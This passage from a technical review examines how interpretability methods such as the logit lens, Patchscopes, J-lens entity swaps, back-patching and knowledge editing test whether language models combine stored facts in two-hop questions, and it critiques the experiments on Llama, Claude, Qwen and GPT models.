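The logit lens is the special case in which the saved state is inserted directly into the final layer. Inserting it into an earlier layer gives the model more layers to interpret it, and the model can write out a full name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this method to follow how Vicuna 13B, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". They took states from the end of the name. Given states from the first two layers, the model wrote "Country in the United Kingdom", evidently for Wales. Given states from layers 4 and 5, it described a royal title, and given the state from layer 6, it described Diana herself.

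The extra layers are also the method's main weakness because, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn, they can add information that was not in the saved state. Suppose the state after layer 8 represents only the song. While processing the target prompt, the model could retrieve the singer's name and output "Stevie Wonder". The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the model had completed the first hop by layer 8.

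A target prompt that asks a question makes this more likely. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined tests that use Patchscopes to extract facts such as a country's currency. As a baseline, they gave the same model the original text and the question, without any saved hidden state. Averaged over six kinds of fact, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64% with the text alone and 38% with Patchscopes, while Ministral 8B scored 68% and 27%. Patchscopes scored lower even though an answer counted as correct if it appeared with any target layer. Success on these tests therefore requires no information beyond the text. In another experiment, the describing model had stored facts that the inspected model had not, and it used them to fill in answers.

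Studies of two-hop questions usually use the same model for both runs, so the knowledge comes from that model, but it is unclear when the model retrieved it. A useful control would be to save the state at "Superstition" from a sentence that does not ask about the singer. If the target run still produces "Stevie Wonder", the name is not evidence that the model had started working on the two-hop question.

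Patchscopes can also match the right entity by accident. States from early layers often produce random text, and *Layer-Order Inversion* notes that this text may contain common names, such as countries and cities, that happen to match the entity a researcher is looking for. Inserting the state at a high layer creates a different problem, because the lower layers still contain the original "x" and later tokens can attend to it, which may spoil the description.

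### Entity recall and consistency in Llama 2

In 2024, before they built SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to test each hop separately. They wrote 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer", and ran them on three Llama 2 models.

For the first hop, they defined an entity recall score. This is the logarithm of the probability that the logit lens gives to the first token of the bridge entity's name, measured at the end of its description:

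EntRec(l) = log p(l)[first token of "Stevie Wonder"]

The researchers compared this score with the scores for two altered prompts. One replaced the song, as in "the singer of 'Thriller'", and the other replaced the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The second comparison matters because a model may associate Stevie Wonder with "Superstition" regardless of the question. If the description had no effect, the original prompt would have the higher score half the time.

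For the second hop, they compared the model's predictions for the two-hop sentence with those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If p₁ is the probability distribution over next tokens for this one-hop sentence and p₂ the distribution for the two-hop sentence, their consistency score is

CnstScore = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂), where H(q, p) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

A higher score means the two sentences lead to more similar predictions. In an invented example with two possible answers, if the model gives "Lula" a probability of 0.8 after the one-hop sentence and 0.5 after the two-hop sentence, the score is −0.80. If the second probability rises to 0.7, the score rises to −0.58. Because the formula does not use the correct answer, the researchers could also use prompts that the model completes wrongly.

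An intervention links the two scores. The researchers calculated the direction in which a small change to the hidden state raises entity recall fastest, and moved the state along it:

ĥ = h + α ∇EntRec(h)

They then checked whether consistency rises as α increases from zero. A rise suggests that when the model recalls Stevie Wonder more strongly, it also relies more on its stored information about his mother. Chance is again 50%, which they confirmed on a model with random parameters.

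The table gives the highest share of prompts that passed each test at any one layer.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, compared with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, compared with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The evidence for the first hop is fairly strong and grows with model size, while the evidence for the second hop is weaker and does not grow with size. The second test also counts any rise in consistency, however small, so the 64% figure does not measure how much the model relied on the bridge entity.

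The 71% for the smallest model comes from the last of its 32 layers. No later layer can use the hidden state there, so whatever it contains about Stevie Wonder could not have contributed to the answer. The 63% at layer 20 is more relevant because later layers could still use the information.

In the smallest model, 46% of prompts passed both tests when the comparison used another song, and 38% did when it used another relation. Chance is 25%. But multiplying the separate pass rates gives about 45% and 40%, which are the rates expected if the two tests were unrelated. Prompts that passed the first test were therefore apparently no more likely to pass the second, whereas they should be more likely to if the hops formed a single process. This is only a rough comparison, since the peaks come from different layers.

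The rates varied widely between types of question. For questions about the president of a country identified by its anthem, the first-hop rate was between 92% and 100% when the comparison used another anthem, and the second-hop rate was between 82% and 89%. But in the largest model, only 5 of the 52 types exceeded 80% on the second hop. Yang and colleagues write that up to 23% of types show strong evidence of the full process in more than 80% of cases, but the threshold they applied to both hops together was 64% (0.8 × 0.8).

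These results are now mainly of historical interest. The prompts were not filtered for shortcuts with the methods the same group later developed, and the experiments did not require the models to recall each fact on its own. Khandelwal and Pavlick have since found that the compositionality gap shrinks with model size in the Llama 3 family, at least up to 70 billion parameters, although the original researchers saw their flat second-hop results as a possible limit of scaling. The variation between types of question has better support, since it appeared again in SOCRATES for countries and years.

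### One hop after another

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used Patchscopes instead of the logit lens and looked for the answer as well as the bridge entity. They used questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". For each model, they removed questions that it could answer without the head entity or without the first relation. They then compared the questions the model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite knowing each of the two facts separately.

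The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. "First layer" is the first layer at which the entity could be decoded, averaged over the cases where Patchscopes found it.

| Entity and position | Correct answers: found | First layer | Wrong answers: found | First layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity, at the head entity | 46% | 8.9 | 46% | 11.9 |
| Bridge entity, at the last token | 37% | 14.3 | 25% | 15.3 |
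| Correct answer, at the last token | 74% | 13.5 | 40% | 17.2 |

Biran and colleagues conclude that the model works through the hops in order. It identifies John Lennon at "Imagine" in the lower layers, attention carries this information to the end of the prompt, and the upper layers retrieve Yoko Ono. If the model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may no longer hold the fact needed for the second hop. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity did appear about three layers later in failures than in successes, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier. The researchers also tested the idea by copying hidden states from later layers into earlier ones.

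For more than half of the correct answers, Patchscopes did not find the bridge entity in the hidden states at the head entity. It may have missed the entity, or the model may have reached the answer another way. Biran and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds and expect other routes to exist.

The procedure can also produce too many hits. For each source layer, the researchers inserted the state into every layer of the target run and sampled three continuations each time. In a model with 32 layers, that makes 96 attempts per source layer, and a single match counted as a hit. If each attempt independently had a one in 1,000 chance of mentioning the right entity by accident, the chance of at least one false hit in the first ten source layers would be about 62%. False hits always make the entity seem to appear earlier than it does. They might also explain some cases where Patchscopes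 found the correct answer although the model gave a wrong one.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

*Layer-Order Inversion* extends this method to longer questions. The researchers tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a benchmark with questions of two to four hops, and kept only the questions where the model answered both the full question and each individual hop correctly. If the model performs the hops in order, the first bridge entity should become decodable before the final answer.

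| Average first layer | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3: first bridge entity, at the head entity | 4.61 | 4.08 | 5.61 |
| Llama 3: answer, at the last token | 10.11 | 4.64 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J: first bridge entity, at the head entity | 4.35 | 3.60 | 5.37 |
| GPT-J: answer, at the last token | 8.38 | 5.05 | 9.47 |

For four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer appears on average at layer 4.24, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.61. The researchers call this layer-order inversion. By this comparison, it occurs only in Llama 3 and only for four-hop questions. GPT-J shows no inversion for questions of any length, but its four-hop averages come from at most 42 questions.

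The pattern is clearer at the last token alone. In Llama 3's four-hop questions, the three bridge entities first appear there at layers 19.43, 13.18 and 6.08, and the answer at 4.24, the reverse of the hop order. But the model may not need the early bridge entities at the last token if it has already used them at the head entity. Biran and colleagues also found that the answer appears slightly before the bridge entity at the last token, and they still concluded that the hops happen in order.

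*Layer-Order Inversion* explains the pattern as broad recall followed by selection. In this account, the lower layers retrieve many entities connected with the question, using both the head entity and the surrounding words. These can include the final answer before the model has identified every bridge entity. Attention in the upper layers then selects the answer. Hop-by-hop order would be only the most common order in which entities appear, and a model would fail when it recalls too little or selects the wrong entity.

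To test whether the early recall matters, the researchers corrupted hidden states one at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, corrupting early states at the last few tokens had a larger effect than corrupting those at the head entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the effect was much weaker at the last tokens than at the head entity. The results therefore support the account most strongly in GPT-J, which shows no inversion on average, and least in Llama 3, where the inversion occurs.

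### Whether the order of appearance is the order of computation

Comparing two positions is less of a problem than it may seem, because information only moves from earlier layers to later ones. If Llama 3 had really worked out an answer by layer 4, that answer could not depend on a bridge entity that first existed after layer 5. The argument fails only if Patchscopes first finds an entity at a different layer from the one where the model first represents it.

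It does appear to differ. To remove accidental hits, the researchers measured how similar each Patchscopes output was to the original question and discarded the least similar 90%. In Llama 3's four-hop questions, the difference between the answer and the first bridge entity shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17 when they filtered across the whole dataset, and to 0.78 when they filtered within each question. The same filters moved the answer's first appearance at the head entity from layer 4.64 to 10.26 and 6.98, respectively, so many of the early hits there were probably accidental. Similarity to the question is a rough criterion, however, since it can discard a correct hit or keep a false one.

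The averages hide a good deal too. The researchers state that two-hop questions show no inversion, which is true of the averages. They also counted individual questions in Llama 3, using only those for which Patchscopes found both entities:

| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with both entities found | 258 | 185 | 116 |
| Answer found before the first bridge entity | 37.2% | 46.0% | 69.8% |

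The answer appeared before the bridge entity in more than a third of the two-hop questions. If this reflects the order of computation, inversion is not limited to long questions, and many two-hop answers do not depend on the bridge entity. If it reflects noise, some of the inversion in four-hop questions is probably noise too. Inversion becomes more common as the number of hops increases, which is the best evidence that the effect is real. But this analysis covers fewer than half of the two-hop and four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, and those questions may not be typical.

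Even if the answer really does appear early, it could be a guess based on the question's wording, which would be a relation–object shortcut. For example, a question that asks for the capital of some country makes capital cities more likely before the model has identified the country, and a longer question offers more such clues. The model might still work through the hops afterwards and arrive at the same city, but a measure based on first appearance would record only the guess. The researchers do not report running the questions without the head entity, which would show how often the answer appears early from the rest of the wording.

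The opposite order does not prove sequential reasoning either. Even if researchers can decode Stevie Wonder at "Superstition", the model may reach "Lula" through a direct association with the song. The broad recall account is difficult to refute because it is compatible with this case and almost any other order. The sequential account is more definite because it predicts that replacing the bridge entity inside the model should change the answer.

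## Changing the intermediate step to see whether the answer follows

A model could complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in two hops, by identifying Texas and then retrieving its capital, Austin. Finding Texas in a hidden state can't establish that the second hop depends on this bridge entity. To test that, a researcher can replace the model's internal representation of Texas with one of California, leave the prompt unchanged, and let the rest of the computation run. If the second hop does depend on the bridge entity, the model should now answer "Sacramento".

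The model must give the answer that the new bridge entity implies, such as "Sacramento" when California replaces Texas. Almost any large disturbance can stop a model from answering "Austin", but few would make it answer "Sacramento". Adding a random vector of the same size shows how often a disturbance alone produces "Sacramento". Inserting an unrelated entity, such as a fruit, shows whether the model names a well-known state capital whenever Texas is missing.

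Texts about California often mention Sacramento, so inserting a vector for California may directly raise the probability of "Sacramento", and the swap would then change the answer without a second hop. To check for this, the researcher can remove the part of the vector that directly favours "Sacramento", or use the same vector with a different question. For example, if the prompt asks for the largest city in the state, the answer should become "Los Angeles".

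### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) uses the Dallas sentence as its introductory example. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, with attribution graphs, which show how strongly each active internal feature contributes to later features and to one particular answer. To draw such a graph, they replace the model's MLPs with transcoders, which are trained to produce nearly the same output from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.

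In this graph, Dallas leads to Texas, and Texas leads to Austin. When the researchers substituted California for Texas inside the model, it answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time. A swap can't show how much each path normally contributes, because the answer changes whenever the inserted state has a stronger effect than the direct path.

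According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, attribution graphs only partially trace a model's intermediate steps, and researchers must test the resulting hypotheses by intervening. The graphs also leave out what attention does, because a transcoder reads and writes only at a single token position. A later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes this as a gap in the original graphs and adds a way to trace why attention heads attend where they do. Interpreting the graphs is also slow, taking an experienced person about two hours per prompt by an estimate cited in *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*.

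*ADAG* (2026) automates some of this work by grouping features and labelling the groups. On a similar question about Dallas, the researchers steered each group in Llama 3.1 8B, artificially changing its activity. Steering many of the groups left the probability of "Austin" at around 95%. Steering the group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7%, while "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. "Oklahoma" may be the start of "Oklahoma City", in which case the model was still retrieving a state capital but had partly lost the information about which state. Steering a group related to capital cities made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%, as if it had completed only the first hop.

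Both results fit a two-step path. In the first case, "Austin" may have remained the most likely answer because of the direct path or because the steering left some information about Texas in place.

### Swaps across many questions

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested swaps on larger sets of questions in newer Claude models. They first needed a vector for each possible bridge entity. To get one, they estimated how a small change to the hidden state after a given layer affects the model's final hidden states, and averaged this effect over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix J(l) for each layer, which turns the logit lens into what they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens:

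p(l) = softmax(LayerNorm(J(l) h(l)) W)

If J(l) leaves the hidden state unchanged, this is the ordinary logit lens. At each layer, the same matrices give every word in the vocabulary a vector pointing in the direction that makes the model more likely to output that word, now or later in the text.

Let v₁ be the vector for "Texas" and v₂ the vector for "California", and let c₁ and c₂ be the amounts of each in the hidden state. The swap exchanges the two amounts:

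ĥ = h + (c₁ − c₂)(v₂ − v₁)

If c₁ is 5 and c₂ is 1, the hidden state loses four units along the Texas direction and gains four along the California direction. Everything outside these two directions stays the same. The researchers do this at every token position in a range of layers.

One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When they replaced the intermediate step "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from "8" to "6". They then tested 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original bridge entity. The answer implied by the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval around 70% is about 56% to 81%, so the difference between Haiku and the larger models may be partly chance.

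The "ant" vector might contain some of the answer "6". To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the vectors for the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. If the "ant" vector worked only because it contained "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the bridge-entity swaps took effect about 17% earlier. This is a median over successful swaps, so a few could still depend on an answer hidden in the vector.

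A more direct check is to use the same swap with several questions. The researchers replaced the model's internal representation of France with that of China in prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". The same swap changed the answers to China's capital and language. Across countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. Because these prompts name the entity, they test only whether later layers use it, not whether the model can work it out first.

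Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers differently, or that the vectors for number words may not match its working representation of numbers. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that a model skipped the bridge entity, especially if the bridge is a year or an atomic number. The J-lens also has vectors only for single-token words, which excludes many people's names.

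To check that the results did not depend on the J-lens vectors, the researchers built another representation of each bridge entity. They averaged the hidden states from prompts that imply the same entity through different clues, and subtracted the average over all entities. They split the resulting vector into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part contained only about 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the J-lens part at its original value. The size of the change to the vector therefore doesn't explain the effect, since the remainder contained most of the variance but swapping it changed far fewer answers as intended.

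A model may also represent an entity without using it for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it read the question. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. They could decode the word "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks.

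*MicroLens* (2026) applies the J-lens to the Dallas sentence in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. Swapping Texas for California at the word "Dallas" made the model answer "Sacramento". Elsewhere in the prompt, the same swap made it name a state instead of a capital. The state answer is not evidence of a second hop, but a test that counted any changed answer as a success would include it.

The J-lens detected Texas at "Dallas" from layer 7, while the logit lens detected it only from layer 22. The layer at which an entity first appears can so depend heavily on the decoding method, which is another reason to be cautious about the order of hops reported in *Layer-Order Inversion*.

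### Swapping the country behind a flag

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extend the method to models that process images as well as text. In their basic test, they show Qwen3-VL-8B a picture of the Canadian flag and ask for the country's capital. The prompt doesn't name Canada, which is the bridge entity between the picture and the answer, "Ottawa".

The model still answered "Ottawa" after the researchers swapped the single vector for "Canada" with the one for "Australia". They then described each country by up to 25 directions instead of one, choosing the combination of vocabulary vectors that best reproduces what is distinctive about that country's hidden state. For Canada, the directions include "Canadian" and "maple". They ran the model on the Australian flag, saved the part of its hidden state along these directions, and inserted it into the run with the Canadian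 flag. The model then answered "Canberra".

Across the set of flags, even five such directions per country changed nearly every answer to the intended capital, while about eight directions chosen from forms and translations of the country's name changed fewer than half. If swapping a single word doesn't change the answer, the reason may therefore be only that one word captures too little of the entity.

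Huang and Wang excluded the names of the capitals when they chose the directions, so that the swap would not insert the answer. But they edited every layer of the language part of the model, including late ones where the run with the Australian flag may already have arrived at "Canberra". If a direction for "Australian" overlaps with the direction for "Canberra", the swap could still copy some of the answer along with the country.

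They also tested whether the country's representation was sufficient and necessary for the model to give the right capital. To test sufficiency, they took a run in which the model saw a plain grey image and answered wrongly, and inserted the country's representation from the run with the flag. With 35 directions, the model then gave the right capital in about 85% of cases. To test necessity, they replaced the country's representation in the flag run with its counterpart from the grey run. The model still answered correctly in most cases. The representation was both sufficient and necessary in only 15% of cases.

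The model may also hold the country in other parts of its hidden state, or it may associate the picture directly with the capital, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do with Dallas and Austin. In all three model families that Huang and Wang tested, the representation was necessary less often in larger models.

They then added a hop, using 40 multi-hop questions about something connected with the capital, such as its region, river or airport code. To answer, the model has to go from flag to country, country to capital, and capital to answer. Replacing only the country could change the final answer. For example, replacing Canada with Greece changed the model's answer about the capital's region from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". The sets of 25 directions again worked better than forms of the country's name. Replacing the capital as well raised the success rate for every type of direction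 set.

The higher success rate may mean that the model uses the capital as a second intermediate step, but replacing more of the hidden state could have a larger effect even if it does not. The example from Greece is also weak because the model wrote "Athens" before "Attica" and may have worked out the region from that word. Some swaps also failed in ways that neither fact explains. When Jamaica replaced Denmark, the airport code changed from Copenhagen's CPH to Singapore's SIN instead of Kingston's KIN.

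### Moving a hidden state to an earlier layer

Biran and colleagues used back-patching to test their explanation that models fail two-hop questions when they identify the bridge entity too late. The method takes three steps:

1. Run the model on a question that it answers wrongly, and save the hidden state at one token after a late layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run the same question again, but insert the saved state at the same token in an earlier layer, such as layer 8.
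3. Let the model continue from there and check its answer.

The state now passes through layers 9 to 20 a second time, which gives the model more computation without new information or training. If the lower layers hold the fact for the second hop, they can apply it now that the model has identified the bridge entity.

The researchers tried this on the failed questions from their Patchscopes comparison, between 202 and 595 per model. They counted a question as repaired if any combination of source and target layer gave the right answer. Back-patching at the end of the head entity's name repaired between 32% (Llama 2 13B) and 66% (Pythia 6.9B) of the questions. Back-patching at the last token of the prompt repaired between 36% and 62%. The last token worked better in all four Llama models, and the head entity worked better in both Pythia models.

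The layers where back-patching succeeded fit the explanation fairly well. At the head entity, it worked more often when the source layer was low in the model, where the first hop usually takes place, and it failed when the researchers inserted the state near the top. At the last token, it worked best when they moved a state from an upper layer to a lower one.

However, these rates are an upper limit on what the method could achieve in practice, because the researchers picked the best pair of layers after seeing the answers. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, and one with 80 layers has 3,160. With so many attempts, some answers will be right by accident, especially common ones such as "English". Inserting states from unrelated questions would show how often this happens. The researchers also report that back-patching preserved 100% of the correct answers, but this means only that each answer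 stayed correct with at least one pair.

Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching is not yet a practical way to improve answers, because nobody knows in advance which layers to choose. They also say that a chain of thought would work far better.

They also measured when information moves from the head entity to the last token, by blocking attention between the two in seven layers at a time and by using two decoding methods. At least one of the three methods detected the transfer in 71% to 97% of cases. In five of the six models, the transfer appeared earlier in failed questions than in successful ones. The researchers suggest that models fail partly because they pass information on before the first hop is complete. But the blocking test could make the transfer seem earlier in failures, because any change in the text counted when the original answer was wrong, while a correct answer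 had to become wrong.

*Layer-Order Inversion* accepts that back-patching works but attributes this to broad recall. In this account, moving a hidden state from a later layer to an earlier one strengthens recall of the right entities, which makes the answer more likely even if the model never works through the hops in order.

Back-patching alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, because more computation in the lower layers would help under either one. If the saved state represents John Lennon, a researcher could also replace him with another musician before moving the state to the earlier layer. If the model then names the other musician's spouse, the second hop depends on the bridge entity. If it still names Yoko Ono, the head entity or the wording probably supplied the answer.

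Later swap experiments support Biran and colleagues' claim that later layers use the bridge entity to reach the answer. They give less support to a strict division between layers for the first hop and layers for the second. In Gurnee and colleagues' clearest example of ordered steps, Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The J-lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 reaching the top of its ranking in successively later layers, and activation patching confirmed the order. But the prompt supplies the numbers in the calculation, so the model does not have to retrieve them from its parameters as it would a fact about a person.

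### Editing the first fact

Researchers can also change the first fact in the model's parameters instead of its hidden states. If they edit the model so that it answers "California" when asked which state Dallas is in, its answer to the question about the capital should change to "Sacramento". This tests whether the two-hop answer depends on the same stored fact that the model uses to answer the single-hop question. Unlike a swap, an edit does not require researchers to find the bridge entity in the hidden states.

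Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE in 2023 to test this. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 3,000 sets of false facts to edit into a model, along with multi-hop questions whose answers should change as a result. The table gives the paper's results for GPT-2 XL as the percentage of correct new answers.

| Editing method | Edited fact | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
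|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 61.5% | 17.8% | 9.8% | 8.5% |
| LoRA | 52.9% | 42.0% | 15.1% | 16.6% |
| CaKE | 76.7% | 46.6% | 33.3% | 42.3% |
| MCircKE | 73.9% | 64.8% | 39.0% | 45.5% |

ROME rewrites a single matrix. LoRA fine-tunes the model with little compute by training small additions to its matrices. CaKE also trains the model on artificial multi-hop questions about the new fact. MCircKE, Zhao and colleagues' own method, first looks for the circuit of connections that most affect the model's answer to a multi-hop question, then fine-tunes only the parts of the model in that circuit.

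Whether an edit carries over to multi-hop questions depends heavily on the editing method. With LoRA, GPT-2 XL gave the edited fact less often than with ROME, but answered more than twice as many two-hop questions correctly. In the larger GPT-J, ROME did better on two-hop questions, with 32.9% correct against 12.6% for LoRA. These figures therefore don't measure how often the original model combined facts. Three of the four methods also scored higher on four-hop questions than on three-hop ones, which suggests that the question sets differ in difficulty or in how easy they are to guess.

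Zhao and colleagues conclude that ROME changes the stored fact but not the pathways that use it in multi-hop questions. In GPT-2 Large, they compared a two-hop question about the video game *Crysis 2* with the matching single-hop question about its developer, Crytek. The model used additional components for the two-hop question, mostly in the middle and later layers. Across 100 cases, attention heads that mainly affected the bridge entity tended to come earlier than heads that mainly affected the final answer. An edit designed for the single-hop question could therefore miss some of the components used for the two-hop question.

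But there are several other reasons why an edit might not carry over:

- The edit itself may have failed. With ROME, GPT-2 XL gave the new fact only 61.5% of the time.
- The model may be unable to answer the new question even without an edit. A researcher can check this with a city that really is in California. If the model cannot name the capital of the state containing Oakland, it will probably fail on Dallas too.
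- The model may answer through a direct association between Dallas and Austin, which the edit leaves in place.
- The model may use a different set of components for the fact in two-hop questions, as Elhelo and colleagues' results suggest.
- The edit may make the word "California" more likely without producing a representation of the state that later layers can use.

Only the direct association would mean that the model reached its original answer without combining facts.

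Suppose a researcher edits the second fact, using ROME to change the capital of Texas to Houston. ROME ties the new fact to the hidden activity at the last token of the name "Texas", but the question about Dallas never contains that name. A model that identifies Texas internally may still not reproduce this activity closely enough to trigger the edit, particularly if it identifies Texas in a layer above the edited one.

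Successful carry-over is easier to interpret, as long as the researcher taught the model only the single fact. If the answer about Dallas then changes to "Sacramento", the model probably combined the new fact with one it already held. CaKE's results are weaker evidence of this because its training includes multi-hop questions. MCircKE trains only on the single fact, but it uses a multi-hop question to choose which parts of the model to train. Fine-tuning those parts may also create a connection the original model lacked. The improvement shows that GPT-2 XL can learn to use an edited fact in longer questions, but not that the model combined facts to answer them before the edit.

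## Training models on invented facts to test combination under control

Even filters such as those in SOCRATES may leave some shortcuts in a test. Researchers can invent the facts to rule out shortcuts that the model learned in earlier training. For example, they might invent a man called Russ who is married to a woman called Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. No web page links Russ to Showing. If the researchers also assign the cities at random, the model can't infer the right one from the names or the wording of the question. Because they write the training texts, they can also make sure that the two facts never appear together.

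The disadvantage is that models normally learn facts in pretraining, where a fact appears among trillions of tokens of other text, often in many contexts. Researchers usually add invented facts by fine-tuning a pretrained model, which may store them differently from the facts it learned earlier. They can instead train a small model from scratch on invented facts alone, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with their biographies, but such a model has not been trained on ordinary text.

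### Two invented facts learned separately

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 chains like the one from Russ to Showing. They divided the chains into two groups:

- For 450 chains, the training data contained both single facts and the two-hop question, once with a chain of thought and once with a direct answer. These examples gave the model a reason to learn how to combine facts.
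- For the other 243 chains, it contained only the two single facts, in separate documents. The two-hop questions about these chains were the test.

Each question appeared in 30 wordings, which makes 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training examples.

All four models learned the single facts and did well on the test questions with a chain of thought, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer directly. The chain-of-thought results also show that the models could use the facts in new questions. The researchers' check on the single facts could not show this, because it used questions from the training data and a model could have passed by memorising the answers.

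For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also measured how probable the correct city was. Throughout training, it was about as probable as a city taken at random from another test question, so strict scoring alone does not explain the failure. OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not allow this check for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's results are also harder to interpret because it did worse with a chain of thought than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

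One possible explanation, similar to Biran and colleagues', is that the models stored the second fact in a lower layer than the first, and so identified Hay too late to look up the second fact. But if the order were random, about half the chains would have their facts in the right order, so this alone cannot explain a complete failure. Balesni and colleagues still tested the explanation on Llama, which has 32 layers. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, then trained all layers on the two-hop examples. The accuracy of direct answers stayed close to chance.

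They also tried to make Llama identify the bridge entity internally. They applied the logit lens to the hidden state after layer 10, at the end of the words that describe the bridge entity, and added a penalty when it did not favour the right name:

L = L_LM + c × L_aux

L_LM is the ordinary training loss, L_aux is the penalty and c is its weight. The penalty fell to zero on the training questions but stayed near chance level on the test questions. So Llama had not learned to identify new bridge entities in this way, and we can't tell from this experiment whether it would have completed the second hop if it had.

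### Facts in the same document

When the researchers put both facts about a chain into the same training document, with the marriage first, Llama did answer some of the test questions correctly without written steps. It also answered some correctly without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts mixed in with those about ten other chains.

Balesni and colleagues count both results as latent reasoning, but they suggest that a shared document teaches the model to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ", a shortcut created by the fine-tuning. Their tests with extra text between the two facts fit this explanation. A few sentences about the couple's height and hobbies made little difference, but facts about other couples lowered accuracy. With ten other couples in between, accuracy fell to chance, although the correct answer remained somewhat more probable than a random one. In such a document,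 many other names precede "Showing", which would weaken a direct link to Russ.

### One invented fact and one real fact

In the last experiment, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama only the first fact. They wrote 17 small datasets that link invented people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then asked about something Llama should know from pretraining, such as who created that language (Martin Odersky).

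Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Averaged over 63 question types, it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out steps. Assuming it could answer only when it knew the real fact, it combined the two facts in about 31% of those cases (0.20 / 0.65). The researchers found that the learning rate, the number of training passes and the use of paraphrases did not explain why this result differed from the one for two invented facts.

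The researchers may be wrong to regard shortcuts as impossible in this experiment. They mention Finland as a possible country of birth for Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. If the dataset does pair them, a model could guess the country's capital from her name alone. The comparison with shuffled answers would not expose this, because shuffling also breaks the link between the name and the answer. But a surname gives no clue to a favourite programming language, so this problem could affect only some of the datasets.

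The paper was first titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, which emphasised the failure with two invented facts. In the current version, Balesni and colleagues conclude that language models are "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning. They warn that an artificial experiment can make an ability look absent, just as a shortcut can make it look present. They could not explain why replacing one invented fact with a real one makes such a difference.

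### A small graph of facts

Experiments with models trained from scratch suggest an explanation. Consider five invented facts:

- Ann's teacher is Bo.
- Cy's teacher is Bo.
- Fay's teacher is Bo.
- Bo's neighbour is Dee.
- Bo's doctor is Eve.

The model trains on all five as single facts. It also trains on two-hop questions, such as "Who is the neighbour of Cy's teacher?". None of these questions uses the facts about Fay's teacher or Bo's doctor, so those two facts are isolated. The other three are practised, meaning they also appear in two-hop training questions. The test uses two-hop questions the model has not seen.

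Boshi Wang and colleagues ran an early experiment of this type in *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2024). Their small transformers first memorised the training questions and only much later began to answer new ones, a delay known as grokking. Zhang and Chen report in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) that this worked only for bridge entities that had already served as bridges in training. Whether a model learns to combine facts or just memorises the answers also depends on how many two-hop examples it sees for each single fact.

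Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, separated the effects of the two hops. They generated 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and kept 5% of these 40,000 facts isolated. An 8-layer transformer trained on all the single facts and on 273,600 two-hop examples. In terms of the small graph, the results were:

| Test question | First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
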